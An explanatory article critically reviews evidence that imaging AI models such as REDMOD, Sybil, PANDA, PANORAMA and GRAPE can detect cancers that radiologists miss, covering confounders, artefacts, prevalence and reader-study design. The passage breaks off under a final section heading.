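The 1,243 controls used in training and testing all stayed free of pancreatic cancer for three years after their scans. BMJ Group reports that the team matched them to the cancer patients by age, sex and scan date. The age match was loose, with the patients averaging 69 years old and the controls 64.

The pancreas tends to shrink and accumulate fat with age, and both changes alter its texture. If ages in each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 11 years, a five-year gap in average age would let age alone separate patients from controls with an AUC of roughly 0.63. Age could therefore account for some of the difference between an AUC of 0.82 and chance (0.5), but not all of it.

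The results over time also have more than one possible explanation. REDMOD's sensitivity declined only slightly on scans taken longer before diagnosis (75%, 75% and 68%), whereas sensitivity on the Swedish mammograms roughly halved between two and six years before diagnosis. A signal from a growing tumour should be weaker on older scans. Goenka's explanation to Live Science was that pancreatic cancer starts to develop 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, so the process would be well under way two or three years before. That would fit a slow change throughout the gland. A lasting trait that raises cancer risk would produce the same flat pattern, as would a difference between patients' and controls' scans that is unrelated to disease.

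For the same reason, the repeat scans are weak evidence that REDMOD detects early cancer. When the same person had another scan some months earlier, REDMOD gave the same result 90–92% of the time, which BMJ Group presents as a sign that the changes reliably indicate later disease. This consistency shows that the score doesn't vary at random, but it could also come from a fatty pancreas, which is as stable between scans as an early cancer and probably more so.

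REDMOD does not show where in the pancreas a cancer might be. Hall explains that radiologists saw no lesions to mark on the training scans, so the team designed the model to assess the whole gland. Researchers therefore cannot check whether it flagged the site of the later tumour, as the Norwegian researchers did for mammograms. The REDMOD team takes the importance of the filtered measurements to mean that the earliest disease disrupts tissue texture at several scales. That is plausible, but other causes of uneven texture would also affect these measurements.

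Other changes on an abdominal CT might also help predict pancreatic cancer. Unexplained weight loss and new diabetes often come before a diagnosis, and a scan would show a shrinking layer of body fat. REDMOD does not use body fat because it measures only what lies inside the outline of the pancreas. Another team's study, *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* (2025), added the main pancreatic duct to its measurements. Its models predicted cancer significantly better with the duct than with pancreatic texture alone, although the duct is not visible on every scan. Radiologists already look for a widened duct, so some of this gain may come from changes they can already see.

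### Why the 2022 model scored 0.98

REDMOD is the Mayo Clinic group's third published attempt, and the reported AUC has fallen each time. In the first, *Radiomics-based Machine-learning Models Can Detect Pancreatic Cancer on Prediagnostic Computed Tomography Scans* (2022), Mukherjee, Patra and colleagues measured 88 features in 155 prediagnostic scans and 265 controls, kept 34 of the features and compared four kinds of classifier. The best, a support vector machine, reached an AUC of 0.98 and identified 43 of the 45 cancers in the test set.

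In 2023 a team led by Panagiotis Korfiatis, also at Mayo Clinic, tried a neural network that worked directly on the images. According to the review *Advancements in Radiomics-Based AI for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, it was trained on 696 cancers and 1,080 controls. MDedge reported that the network had an AUC of 0.91 on prediagnostic scans. The table compares the three models and includes the radiologists' 2022 results from Ridley, in *CT radiomics, AI can yield early detection of pancreatic cancer*.

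| | 2022 radiomics model | 2023 neural network | REDMOD (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scans (cancer / control) | 45 / 83 | – | 63 / 430 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75% | 73.0% |
| Specificity | 90.3% | 90% | 81.1% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 33.3% and 31.1% | – | 38.9% (pooled) |
| Radiologists' specificity | 92.8% and 81.9% | – | 92.2% (average) |
| Specificity on the 80 NIH scans | 96.2% | – | 87.5% |

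The 2023 network and REDMOD both have a median lead time of 475 days. Two different models are unlikely to have the same median by chance, so the studies probably share patients. If so, the figure reflects when those patients happened to be scanned, not how early the software can detect the disease.

The larger share of controls in the 2026 test does not explain the drop in AUC from 0.98 to 0.82, because AUC does not depend on how common the cancer is. The newer scans do not seem to have been harder either, since the radiologists had slightly higher sensitivity and specificity in 2026 than in 2022. Even on the same 80 public scans, REDMOD raised 10 false alarms and the 2022 model raised 3, though REDMOD's lower threshold may account for some of the 10.

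Three things about how the 2022 model was built and tested could still have inflated the result. First, the team may have used the test scans to choose the model's 34 features. The abstract lists the choice of features before the random split into training and test scans. If the team used all 420 scans to choose them, it selected features partly for how well they worked on the test scans. With a few hundred scans, this can raise the AUC considerably.

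The way the pancreas was outlined is another possible cause. In 2022 people traced it by hand, as *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* notes, whereas REDMOD outlines it automatically, using the same method for every scan. Texture measurements depend on exactly where the border runs. If the people tracing knew which scans came from future cancer patients, or if different people traced the two groups, the outlines could have carried information about the diagnosis.

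The choice of controls probably mattered as well. The 2022 controls were people with a normal pancreas. For the 2026 study, the team aimed for controls that reflected ordinary clinical conditions, which would include more pancreases with harmless abnormalities. It is easier for a classifier to separate future cancers from normal pancreases than from that mixture. Mayo Clinic has not reported an experiment that separates these explanations, such as running the 2022 model on the 2026 test set.

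Other groups' early results have the same weakness. *Advancements in Radiomics-Based AI for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* describes a 2022 study by Qureshi and colleagues that reached 86% accuracy using 36 controls, 36 prediagnostic scans and 36 scans from the time of diagnosis. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledged that so little data may have led to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its own sample. The Mayo Clinic figures fell from 0.98 to 0.82, which suggests that 0.82 is the most credible of them and that it could fall again in the next, harder test.

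### What *Gut* made of it, and the AI-PACED study

In a May 2026 *Gut* editorial on REDMOD, *Seeing the unseen: AI radiomics unmasking occult pancreatic cancer?*, Michl and Roth call earlier diagnosis the central unmet need in the field, since doctors very rarely come across pancreatic cancer before it causes symptoms. They write that AI tools of this kind open "intriguing new avenues".

The next evidence should come from AI-PACED (Artificial Intelligence for Pancreatic Cancer Early Detection), which Mayo Clinic describes as a prospective trial for people at raised risk because of new-onset diabetes and a high score on a validated risk calculator. Goenka has named one such calculator, ENDPAC, which estimates the risk of pancreatic cancer in people with new diabetes. Participants have a series of CT scans, which REDMOD analyses, and give samples for a biobank. Mayo Clinic describes the study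 as enrolling, while AGA reported that it was still in development.

Restricting the study to a high-risk group makes sense. Tatjana Crnogorac-Jurcevic, a pathologist at Queen Mary University of London who was not involved in REDMOD, told Live Science that pancreatic cancer is too uncommon for general screening like that for breast or colon cancer. She thought surveillance was feasible for people with a family history, certain mutations or new diabetes. Even among them, cancer will be much rarer than in the REDMOD test set, where 13% of the scans came from people later diagnosed with it. The phrase "low-prevalence setting" in the paper's title is accurate only compared with studies that used nearly equal numbers of scans from future patients and controls. Goenka told AGA that nobody has yet tested the model at the prevalence expected in clinical use.

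AI-PACED will also have to establish how doctors should follow up a flag. In breast screening, a suspicious score leads to more images of a particular spot, but a REDMOD flag refers to the whole pancreas, where radiologists may see nothing. Goenka acknowledged that there is no agreed procedure for resolving such cases. An endoscopic ultrasound could find a small tumour, or it could find nothing and leave the doctor unsure whether the software was wrong or had detected a cancer before the ultrasound could show it.

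REDMOD is not the only imaging AI without evidence of benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, the October 2026 review, found no proof that any imaging AI had led to earlier-stage diagnosis, more operations or longer survival. This finding includes PANDA, a model that detects existing tumours on CT scans taken without contrast medium and has been validated in much larger studies than REDMOD.

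### Sybil and six years of lung cancer risk

Sybil is a model that estimates lung cancer risk from one low-dose CT scan, the kind used in lung screening. It gives the probability of a diagnosis within one to six years and needs no information about age or smoking. Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital developed it on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, and described it in their 2023 paper, *Sybil*.

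Sybil's design resembles Mirai's, and several of the same researchers worked on both. A three-dimensional network processes the whole scan, and two steps then summarise its output. One keeps the strongest response to each pattern anywhere in the chest, and the other, an attention layer, learns how much weight to give each region. As in Mirai, a final additive-hazard layer starts from a base risk and adds to it for each later year, up to six years.

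Sybil was trained partly on visible findings, using boxes that radiologists had drawn around cancers on some of the scans. According to *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025), the training penalised the model for wrong predictions, for attention outside those boxes, and for attention to the wrong lung. The finished model does not need the boxes. The developers trained it five times and averaged the outputs.

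Sybil was tested on 6,282 scans from the screening trial, 8,821 from Massachusetts General Hospital and 12,280 from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan (HealthDay, 2023). Its AUCs for cancer diagnosed within a year ranged from 0.85 to 0.95, according to CTSNet's *Sybil*. These are higher than REDMOD's 0.82 and the long-range breast results, but they aren't directly comparable. The test scans included those with suspicious nodules, and a cancer diagnosed within a year of a screening scan is often one that a radiologist spotted on that scan. Sybil's one-year AUC is therefore weak evidence that it can detect cancers that radiologists cannot see.

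Sybil does less well over longer intervals, which are more informative. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* tested it on 10,573 scans from 6,127 people in routine screening between 2015 and 2021. The one-year AUC was 0.89 for both women and men. At six years it was 0.87 for women but 0.79 for men, even though most of the people in Sybil's training data were men.

Sybil did much worse in a group where everyone had a nodule. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) tested it on hospital patients whose nodules had not gone away and found a one-year AUC of 0.666. The median score was clearly higher for patients with cancer (0.031) than for the others (0.011), but the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. Many of these patients had scans with contrast medium, and Sybil had not been trained on such scans, but the AUC was still only 0.678 in the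 121 patients scanned without it.

Much of Sybil's success in screening probably comes from telling people with a worrying nodule from people without one, an advantage that disappears when all the patients have a nodule. Differences between the hospitals' scans could also contribute, since *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* points out that Sybil's score changes with slice thickness and with the software filter used to build the image.

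### Removing the nodules and scoring again

The most direct evidence of what Sybil responds to comes from *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on altered scans. The team trained a generative model to fill a blanked-out part of a lung scan with plausible tissue. Because nodules occupy a tiny part of the lung, the model nearly always fills the gap with healthy tissue. This let the team erase a nodule, leave the rest of the scan untouched and measure how far Sybil's score fell.

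The method depends on the fillings looking real, so the team showed two radiologists 40 small blocks of lung, half real and half altered. The radiologists told them apart with 57% accuracy, which is statistically no better than guessing. That is reassuring, but 40 blocks is a small test, and a network may detect traces of editing that a radiologist does not.

For a scan with N nodules, the researchers produced every combination of nodules kept and erased, 2^N versions in all, and ran Sybil on each. They then fitted the formula

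f ≈ μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

Here f is Sybil's base risk on the log-odds scale, and nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if it is erased. Each φᵢ is the contribution of nodule i, φᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having nodules i and j together, and μ is the score of the same scan with all known nodules erased. In most patients, the single-nodule terms alone reproduced Sybil's scores almost perfectly, and the pair terms accounted for nearly all of the remaining difference. Sybil therefore behaves as if it adds the nodules' contributions to a background score for that patient.

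The team calculated the percentage of the predicted risk that disappears when the nodules are erased. If erasing them lowers a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 4%, the nodules account for 60% of it. They did this for LUNA25, a public set of 4,069 scans, and for an internal set of 243 scans with more severe disease. In LUNA25, biopsy confirmed the cancers and two years without growth confirmed that the other nodules were benign.

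The confirmed cancers in LUNA25 fell into two clusters, one in which the nodules contributed much of Sybil's risk score and another in which they contributed almost nothing and the score came from the rest of the chest. One patient with cancer correctly received a high score even though the nodules, individually, slightly lowered it. Nodules contributed more in the internal set. This may partly be because the team had exact nodule outlines for that set but only spheres around a known point for LUNA25, where any part of a nodule outside its sphere would count as background.

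Sybil also responded to objects unrelated to cancer. In one healthy patient, half of the predicted risk came from two heart-monitor electrodes stuck to the chest. In another scan, the attention layer focused on what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that Sybil had learned to associate electrodes with seriously ill patients. Erasing random patches of lung hardly changed the score, so Sybil does not react to every edit.

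The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting real nodules from one patient's scan into another's about 200,000 times. The same nodule raised the score more in the upper lobes than in the lower ones, which agrees with established clinical risk calculators. Malignant nodules raised the score less near the outer edge of the lung, even though adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually starts there. The researchers suspect this happens because the network pads the borders of its input with zeros, which can weaken its response there.

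If Sybil can detect cancer that no radiologist sees, that signal would be part of the background score μ, which remains after the visible nodules are erased. But μ would also include everything else that makes lung cancer more likely, such as emphysema from smoking. Sobieski and colleagues found that μ tended to rise with the patient's age, and suggest that Sybil infers age from features such as bone density. Their data do not show whether any of μ comes from early cancer. Researchers could test this by comparing people of the same age and smoking history who have no nodule on the scan, and checking whether a higher μ still predicts who develops cancer, and in which lung.

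## Cancers confirmed by a better test but hidden on the image the AI reads

Some studies run the software on images from patients whose cancer pathologists have confirmed, choosing a poorer image from around the same time on which radiologists struggle to see the tumour. The researchers know that the cancer was there, and a better scan usually shows them where. By contrast, when software flags a scan taken two years before a diagnosis, nobody can establish whether the tumour already existed.

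In these studies, "invisible" means invisible on the kind of image the AI reads. This is a weaker claim than detecting cancer years ahead, because doctors could have found the tumour with an existing test, but it is easier to prove. Finding these tumours is useful in practice because hospitals take huge numbers of the poorer images for other reasons and cannot give every patient the better test.

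The drawback of such a study is that it leaves out tumours that the better test also misses, and many of the tumours it includes had already grown so large that the patient went to a doctor.

### How PANDA's developers labeled tumours on plain CT

A plain CT scan lacks the contrast medium that makes most pancreatic tumours stand out, so radiologists long considered it impossible to identify pancreatic cancer this way. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presents PANDA, a detection model developed at several hospitals and at Damo Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba.

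The team trained PANDA on plain scans from 3,208 patients at one Shanghai institution. Of these, 1,431 had pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the common and deadly form of pancreatic cancer, 839 had other lesions such as cysts, and 938 had a normal pancreas. Surgical pathology confirmed the lesions, and two years of follow-up confirmed the normal cases.

A network learns faster to find small lesions if the training images show where they are, but radiologists could not reliably outline the tumours on plain scans. The same patients also had contrast-enhanced scans, so an experienced radiologist drew the outlines on those. Registration software then aligned each pair of scans by computing a transformation T that maps every point x of the plain scan to the matching point T(x) of the contrast scan. A point x counts as tumour if T(x) lies inside the drawn outline. PANDA was therefore trained on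 plain scans with tumour outlines taken from the contrast scans. REDMOD could not be trained this way because its patients had no visible tumour on any scan from that time.

PANDA uses three networks in sequence. The first locates the pancreas. The second outlines any lesion inside it and gives the probability that there is one. The second network is trained to minimize L = L_seg + 0.3 L_cls, where L_seg measures the mismatch between its outline and the transferred outline, and L_cls measures the error in its probability. The team set the probability threshold so that specificity was 99% on the training patients. If the second network finds a lesion, the third sorts it into one of eight types, including ductal cancer.

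### PANDA and radiologists on the same patients

Cao and colleagues tested PANDA on 291 new patients from the same institution, of whom 108 had ductal cancer, 67 had another lesion and 116 had a normal pancreas. Thirty-three radiologists from 12 institutions read the same plain scans, knowing each patient's age and sex, and classified each case as ductal cancer, another lesion or normal. PANDA's sensitivity for ductal cancer was 34.1 percentage points higher than the average reader's, and its specificity was 6.3 points higher.

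In a separate experiment, 15 pancreatic specialists read the contrast-enhanced scans of the same patients. PANDA, which read only the plain scans, was 13.0 percentage points more sensitive to ductal cancer and about as specific. A Japanese group later made a similar comparison with its own software, trained to read both kinds of scan. Atsuhiro Masuda of Kobe University presented the results at a Berlin conference, and Medicom (2025) reported them. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, for pancreatic cancer. The radiologists' figures in the PANDA column are calculated from the reported differences.

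| Reader and image | PANDA study | Kobe study |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, plain CT | 58.5% / 91.0% | 53.4% / 99.5% |
| Radiologists, contrast-enhanced CT | 79.6% / 96.8% | 88.9% / 99.3% |
| Software, plain CT | 92.6% / 97.3% | 83.9% / 92.0% |
| Software, contrast-enhanced CT | – | 98.9% / 93.0% |

In the Kobe study, sensitivity without contrast medium fell by about 36 percentage points for the readers and 15 for the software. So the plain scan still holds much of the information, and people extract less of it than the software does. The software's advantage is somewhat smaller than it looks, because it raised false alarms on 8% of the people without cancer, compared with 0.5% for the readers. PANDA had both higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than the average reader, so a lower threshold for flagging cancer cannot explain its lead.

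Even so, the radiologists could see most of these tumours. PANDA's sensitivity for detecting any kind of lesion was only 14.7 points higher than the average reader's, which means that the average reader noticed something in about 80% of patients with a lesion. Much of the 34-point gap must therefore come from readers who saw an abnormality but did not call it cancer. Training also mattered, as some junior radiologists recognised as few as 17% of the ductal cancers.

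At least a month later, the 33 radiologists read the scans again, this time with PANDA's outlines and probabilities. Their average sensitivity for ductal cancer rose by 20.5 points, to about 79%. PANDA alone reached 92.6%, so the readers overruled it in a fair number of cases where it was right.

Cao and colleagues offer two reasons why PANDA outperformed radiologists. It was trained on lesion outlines and pathology results, which radiologists never get as feedback on plain scans, and software is more sensitive than the eye to small differences in grey. Radiologists could presumably learn to see more of these tumours if the first reason explains the gap, but not if the second does.

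PANDA can also detect pancreatic cancer from secondary signs, such as a widened pancreatic duct. Chest CT scans often stop partway down the pancreas, but PANDA flagged 75% of patients with ductal cancer whose tumour lay entirely outside the image.

### From a Shanghai test to daily use in Ningbo

More than half of the patients in the reader study had a lesion. To test PANDA where lesions are rare, the team ran it on stored scans of 20,530 consecutive patients at the Shanghai hospital, including people who came for a routine physical examination. The abstract gives a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for this group, and press reports have repeated those figures.

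These figures cover only some of the 20,530 people. On the first 16,420, PANDA detected 84.6% of the lesions, with a specificity of 99.0%. The team then retrained it on its mistakes and tested the new version on the other 4,110. The 99.9% specificity comes from that smaller group. It also excludes false alarms caused by other diseases in or near the pancreas, which made up about half of the false alarms in the first group (80 of 156).

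In the first group, PANDA did better on ductal cancer alone, with a sensitivity of 95.5%, a specificity of 99.8% and a positive predictive value of 56%. But ductal cancer was about 20 times as common in this group (44 of 16,420 patients) as in adults in general (13 per 100,000, according to Cao and colleagues). At that lower rate, they expect 11 true and 100 false alarms per 100,000 people, a positive predictive value of about 10%. Their estimate uses the adjusted specificity. With the 99.8% measured in the first group, the false alarms would double and the positive predictive value would fall to about 5%.

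In the Shanghai group, PANDA detected 31 lesions that the hospital had missed at the patient's first visit, most of them cysts or pancreatitis. Two of the group's 76 ductal cancers were among them, which gives a rough count of the cancers doctors had not found by other means. A general hospital would probably miss more, because a specialist hospital like this one can order contrast scans whenever it suspects something.

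The Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University began using PANDA in November 2024 as part of a clinical trial. The hospital runs it on abdominal and chest scans ordered for other reasons, and pancreatic specialists review the alerts. By March 2025 PANDA had screened over 30,000 people and found seven early-stage cases, according to Caixin Global's *AI boosts early detection rate for a particularly deadly cancer* (2025). Oman Observer's *AI is finding deadly tumours that doctors might miss* (2026) reported that PANDA had by then analysed more than 180,000 scans and found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them early. One of the patients with cancer, Qiu Sijun, was scanned after a routine diabetes check and had the tumour removed.

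PANDA had raised about 1,400 alerts by then, and the doctors decided that about 300 needed follow-up. About one in 60 alerts was therefore a cancer, or one in 12 of those the doctors pursued. The second figure is close to what Cao and colleagues had predicted for the general population, although these patients had all come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea. Zhu said that several of the scans had caused no concern until PANDA flagged them.

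*AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026), a Hangzhou newspaper article, gives a newer and much higher count of 84 pancreatic cancers in more than 240,000 scans by early August 2026. It says 43 of the cancers were early and reports 38 operations intended to cure. That would mean about 60 cancers in the latest 60,000 scans, after about 24 in the first 180,000. The detection rate is unlikely to have suddenly risen eightfold, so the newer total may include cancers that doctors had already suspected. Neither count shows how many cancers PANDA missed, because nobody has reported what happened to the people it cleared.

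The same article mentions a trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screened group were alive after one year, against 49% in the comparison group. It does not give the number of patients or explain how they were grouped. Earlier diagnosis also lengthens survival measured from diagnosis, even if the patient dies on the same date as they would have without it.

### PANORAMA and the cancers that contrast scans hide

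Radiologists miss pancreatic tumours even on contrast-enhanced CT, the standard test for the disease. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of these missed tumours software could detect. The study, PANORAMA, gave developers a public set of scans for training and withheld a test set of 1,130 patients from the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. Tissue samples confirmed every cancer, and either a tissue sample or at least three years of follow-up confirmed that the other patients did not have it. The researchers registered their main question and analysis in advance, which few studies in this field do.

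In a subset of 391 patients, 144 of them with cancer, the AI system reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the 68 participating radiologists. The AI's advantage was much smaller than PANDA's on plain scans, since radiologists do far better when the image shows more.

According to This Week Health's *AI System Surpasses Radiologists in Detecting Pancreatic Cancer on CT Scans*, the system had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 83.5%, and produced 38% fewer false positives than the radiologists. These numbers imply that the radiologists wrongly suspected cancer in about a quarter of the patients without it. They would be unlikely to do that in daily work, but here they knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer.

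Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, praise the study's design but list several limitations. The radiologists had no clinical history, earlier scans or blood tests. The median tumour measured 30.7 mm, and only 6% were in the smallest size class, so the study provides little evidence about early cancers. Every algorithm had to produce a map of suspicious areas, but the study did not evaluate these maps, so it cannot rule out that the software relied on a widened duct instead of the tumour.

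Hunsaker and colleagues also expect many more false alarms in practice. They put the cancer rate in people with a strong family history at about 1.56%. Among 1,000 such people, a test with PANORAMA's sensitivity and a specificity of about 84% would flag 13 of the 16 with cancer and more than 150 without it. Dawid Rutkowski, one of the study's leaders, told Karolinska Institutet (2025) that the next step is prospective testing in clinical practice, "with great caution and care".

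### Stomach, bowel and oesophagus on plain CT

Damo Academy and its partner hospitals have since applied PANDA's method to other organs. Cancer is harder to detect in the stomach than in the pancreas, because the stomach's shape changes with its contents and an early cancer lies within a lining about 1 mm thick. A team led from Zhejiang Cancer Hospital published the stomach model, GRAPE, in 2025 (described in Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances, comparative performance, and data requirements of artificial intelligence-assisted technologies*). The team trained it on 3,470 patients with stomach cancer and 3,250 without, using tumour outlines drawn on contrast-enhanced scans to guide it.

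GRAPE had a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Radiologists reading without it scored 21.8 points lower on sensitivity and 14 points lower on specificity, according to the South China Morning Post. At other hospitals, GRAPE's sensitivity was 81.7% and its specificity 90.5%, so it wrongly flagged 9.5% of patients without the cancer, compared with 3.2% at the training hospitals.

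The team then ran GRAPE on 78,593 consecutive scans from the cancer hospital and two regional ones. In the regional hospitals, 24% and 18% of the people it rated as high-risk had stomach cancer. Those proportions are very high for a test of this kind because the disease was much more common among these patients than in the general population. Together with the reported sensitivity and specificity, the proportions imply that about 2% and 3% of the patients had stomach cancer, whereas China's 360,000 new cases a year amount to about 0.03% of its population. About three quarters of the cancers had also grown beyond the two earliest size stages. In seven patients, GRAPE flagged a plain scan taken 2 to 10 months before the diagnosis.

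Before anyone uses GRAPE to screen whole populations, Zhang and colleagues want to know how many people would have an unnecessary gastroscopy because of it. Zhejiang Cancer Hospital is recruiting for a prospective study with a target of one million people, according to MedPath's *Clinical Evaluation of GRAPE Model for Gastric Cancer Screening*.

AJMC (2026) reported that a model for detecting bowel cancer on plain CT exceeded ten radiologists by 20.4 points in sensitivity and 5.4 points in specificity. To label plain CT scans for EAGLE, a model for oesophageal cancer, its developers took the position of each lesion from endoscopy and pathology reports. Specialists then outlined the lesion on a contrast-enhanced scan, and image registration transferred the outline to the plain scan. 申's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *不插管的食管癌筛查，达摩院从一张肺部CT开始*, gives EAGLE's sensitivity as nearly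 90% for cancer and 52.5% for precancerous lesions. In a simulation on people at high risk, sending only those EAGLE flagged to endoscopy cut the number of endoscopies per malignant lesion found from 59 to 19.

The article opens with a patient whose chest scan, done for pneumonia two years before his diagnosis, already showed a thickened oesophagus. Nobody noticed because the radiologist was looking at the lungs. The tumour was overlooked, in the sense used for mammograms above, rather than occult. In a reader study, radiologists know which organ to examine, so the results don't measure the advantage software has in ordinary work from checking every organ on every scan.

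### Breast cancers that do not show on a mammogram

In *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,890 breast cancers found with ultrasound at Asan Medical Center in Seoul. A breast radiologist had seen no sign of 128 of them (6.8%) on the mammogram. The team ran an early version of Lunit's detection model, which researchers later used in Norway and Sweden, on those 128 mammograms. Lunit took part in the study.

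The software scored 49 of the 128 occult cancers above its threshold of 10 out of 100. For each of the 49, a radiologist compared the place the software rated most suspicious with the ultrasound, MRI and pathology findings. The place was correct in 40 cases, or 31.3% of the 128. In the other nine, the software had marked something else, such as uneven glandular tissue or a view with a faulty brightness setting. A random mark would rarely land on a tumour that is typically 1 to 2 cm across, so 40 correct marks out of 49 are good evidence that the mammograms contained a sign the radiologist had not seen.

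But every woman in the Seoul study had cancer, so it cannot show how often the software marks a healthy breast. A program that marked every breast would have scored 100%. Suppose that among 1,000 women with normal mammograms, 5 have an occult cancer. At 31.3%, the software would find one or two of them. If it also marked 50 healthy women, doctors would examine about 30 women for each cancer found. If it marked 300 healthy women, they would examine about 190.

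Of the occult cancers, 15.6% scored 53.3 or higher. Kim and colleagues cite another study in which that score was the cutoff for the top 2% of scores from the same software. If the 2% figure also applied to women like theirs, the software would be flagging occult cancers at about eight times the rate of other mammograms. The figure may not apply, because the women whose cancers the software found were 44 years old on average, and nearly all had dense breasts. ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that offers MRI to women with high scores on normal mammograms, can count the false alarms directly.

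The cancers in the Seoul study were not especially early either. Of the 40 women whose tumours the software marked, 19 could feel a lump, compared with 10 of the 88 whose tumours it did not mark. The marked tumours were larger and had spread to the armpit lymph nodes more often (30% against 9%). Some of the mammograms showed a small marker that staff stick to the skin over a lump. In one published example, this marker and the software's mark are in the same quarter of the breast. The software might be responding to the marker itself, which could be ruled out only by testing it on mammograms of women with a marker and no cancer.

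The evidence that these cancers were occult is also thin, because a single radiologist judged each mammogram. That radiologist knew the clinical findings and often had other scans available, which makes the judgement stricter than a blind reading, but another reader might still have seen something.

### Prostate biopsies that missed the tumour

A biopsy can also miss a cancer. When a man has a raised blood level of the protein prostate-specific antigen (PSA), doctors use a needle to take thin cores of tissue from his prostate. If the needle passes beside a tumour, the pathologist correctly reports benign tissue. Chelebian, Avenel and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of tumour indicating morphological changes in benign prostate biopsies through AI*, asked whether that tissue shows signs of the nearby cancer.

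They collected such biopsies from 232 Swedish men. Half were diagnosed with significant prostate cancer within 30 months, and the other half stayed free of cancer for at least eight years. The team matched the two groups by age, PSA level and year of diagnosis, so these factors can't explain a difference in score. The model separated the groups with an AUC of 0.82. *AI can find cancer pathologists miss* (Gunnarsson, 2025) reports that the patterns the model ranked as most informative included changes in the tissue around the glands, which other studies had also observed.

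"Invisible" has another meaning here, because the slide contained no tumour for the pathologist to see. No better test confirmed a tumour at the time, either. The team infers that one was present from a diagnosis up to 30 months later. This is safer than inferring it over six years, but some of the cancers may have arisen in between.

Carolina Wählby, the senior researcher, said in a news release quoted by Urology Times (2025) that in "more than 80% of samples" from men who later developed cancer, AI could find signs that pathologists had not observed. The AUC of 0.82 does not support this figure, because an AUC is not the share of cancers flagged. That share depends on the threshold, and it comes with a false-alarm rate that the release does not give.

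The researchers suggest using such a score to decide how soon a man with a benign biopsy should have another. The model would first need testing on current biopsies. *Undetected cancer in clinical prostate biopsies* (Chelebian, Wählby and Bergh), which describes the dataset, notes that doctors took these samples from set locations without MRI guidance. When doctors use MRI to aim the needle at a suspicious area, they should miss fewer tumours, and those they still miss may leave different traces.

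## Experiments on what radiologists can and cannot see

Showing that software detects signs radiologists cannot see requires evidence of what radiologists can see, which usually comes from a reader study. Researchers assemble images from patients whose outcomes they know, shuffle them and ask a group of radiologists to judge each one. They then score the radiologists and the software against the same reference standard. The radiologists' scores depend on their eyesight and training, but also on how the researchers set up the test.

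### What moves the result of a reader study

Perception researchers often score readers with d′ (d-prime), where d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of cancers the reader flags, F is the share of healthy images the reader flags, and z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A reader who flags 75% of the cancers and 25% of the healthy images has a d′ of about 1.35.

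Unlike sensitivity, d′ accounts for how readily a reader flags a scan. In the REDMOD comparison, the radiologists' results give a d′ of 1.14, against 1.49 for the software. If the radiologists' levels of suspicion follow a normal curve, they would have caught about 60% of the cancers if they had flagged scans as readily as REDMOD did, compared with the 46% estimated above for random extra flags. More than half of REDMOD's 34-point lead in sensitivity may therefore come from the radiologists' caution.

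Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a rating from 0 to 100 and calculating an AUC, but this can give a different result from a d′ based on a single cutoff. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists who saw mammograms for half a second with others who had unlimited time. On images taken before a cancer diagnosis, the radiologists with unlimited time had a higher d′ with a cutoff rating of 50, but their AUC was not reliably higher.

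Time limits matter more when radiologists can search the image. Raat and colleagues cite experiments in which radiologists reached a d′ of 1.9 on mammograms with unlimited time, and about 1 when they saw the images for only a quarter of a second. In the clinic, radiologists spend a little over two minutes on a routine screening examination.

Most reader studies also contain a far higher proportion of cancers than radiologists see at work. Raat and colleagues told the readers in their study that half of the women had cancer or would soon develop it. In the Norwegian screening cohort, the proportion at the third round was about one in a hundred. People tend to miss rare targets, a problem discussed in Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's 2013 paper on missed breast cancers, *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*. A set with many cancers can therefore overstate how sensitive radiologists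 are in practice.

Withholding earlier images has the opposite effect. In practice, radiologists compare a new image with earlier ones, and a change may be the only clue. The PANORAMA readers had no earlier scans, so the study fairly compares what people and software extract from a single image, but it gives little evidence of what radiologists would miss with the patient's full file.

Knowing the outcome also makes radiologists seem better at spotting early cancer. In an informed review like the Norwegian one, ordinary tissue at the known cancer site may start to look suspicious.

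The choice of healthy images can affect the result. Raat and colleagues found afterwards that their prediagnostic mammograms happened to show less dense breasts than their normal ones. Untrained volunteers rated the prediagnostic images as more normal, apparently because they judged by density. The radiologists still rated the prediagnostic images as more abnormal, and the difference would probably have been larger if the two sets had been matched for density.

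### Half a second with a mammogram

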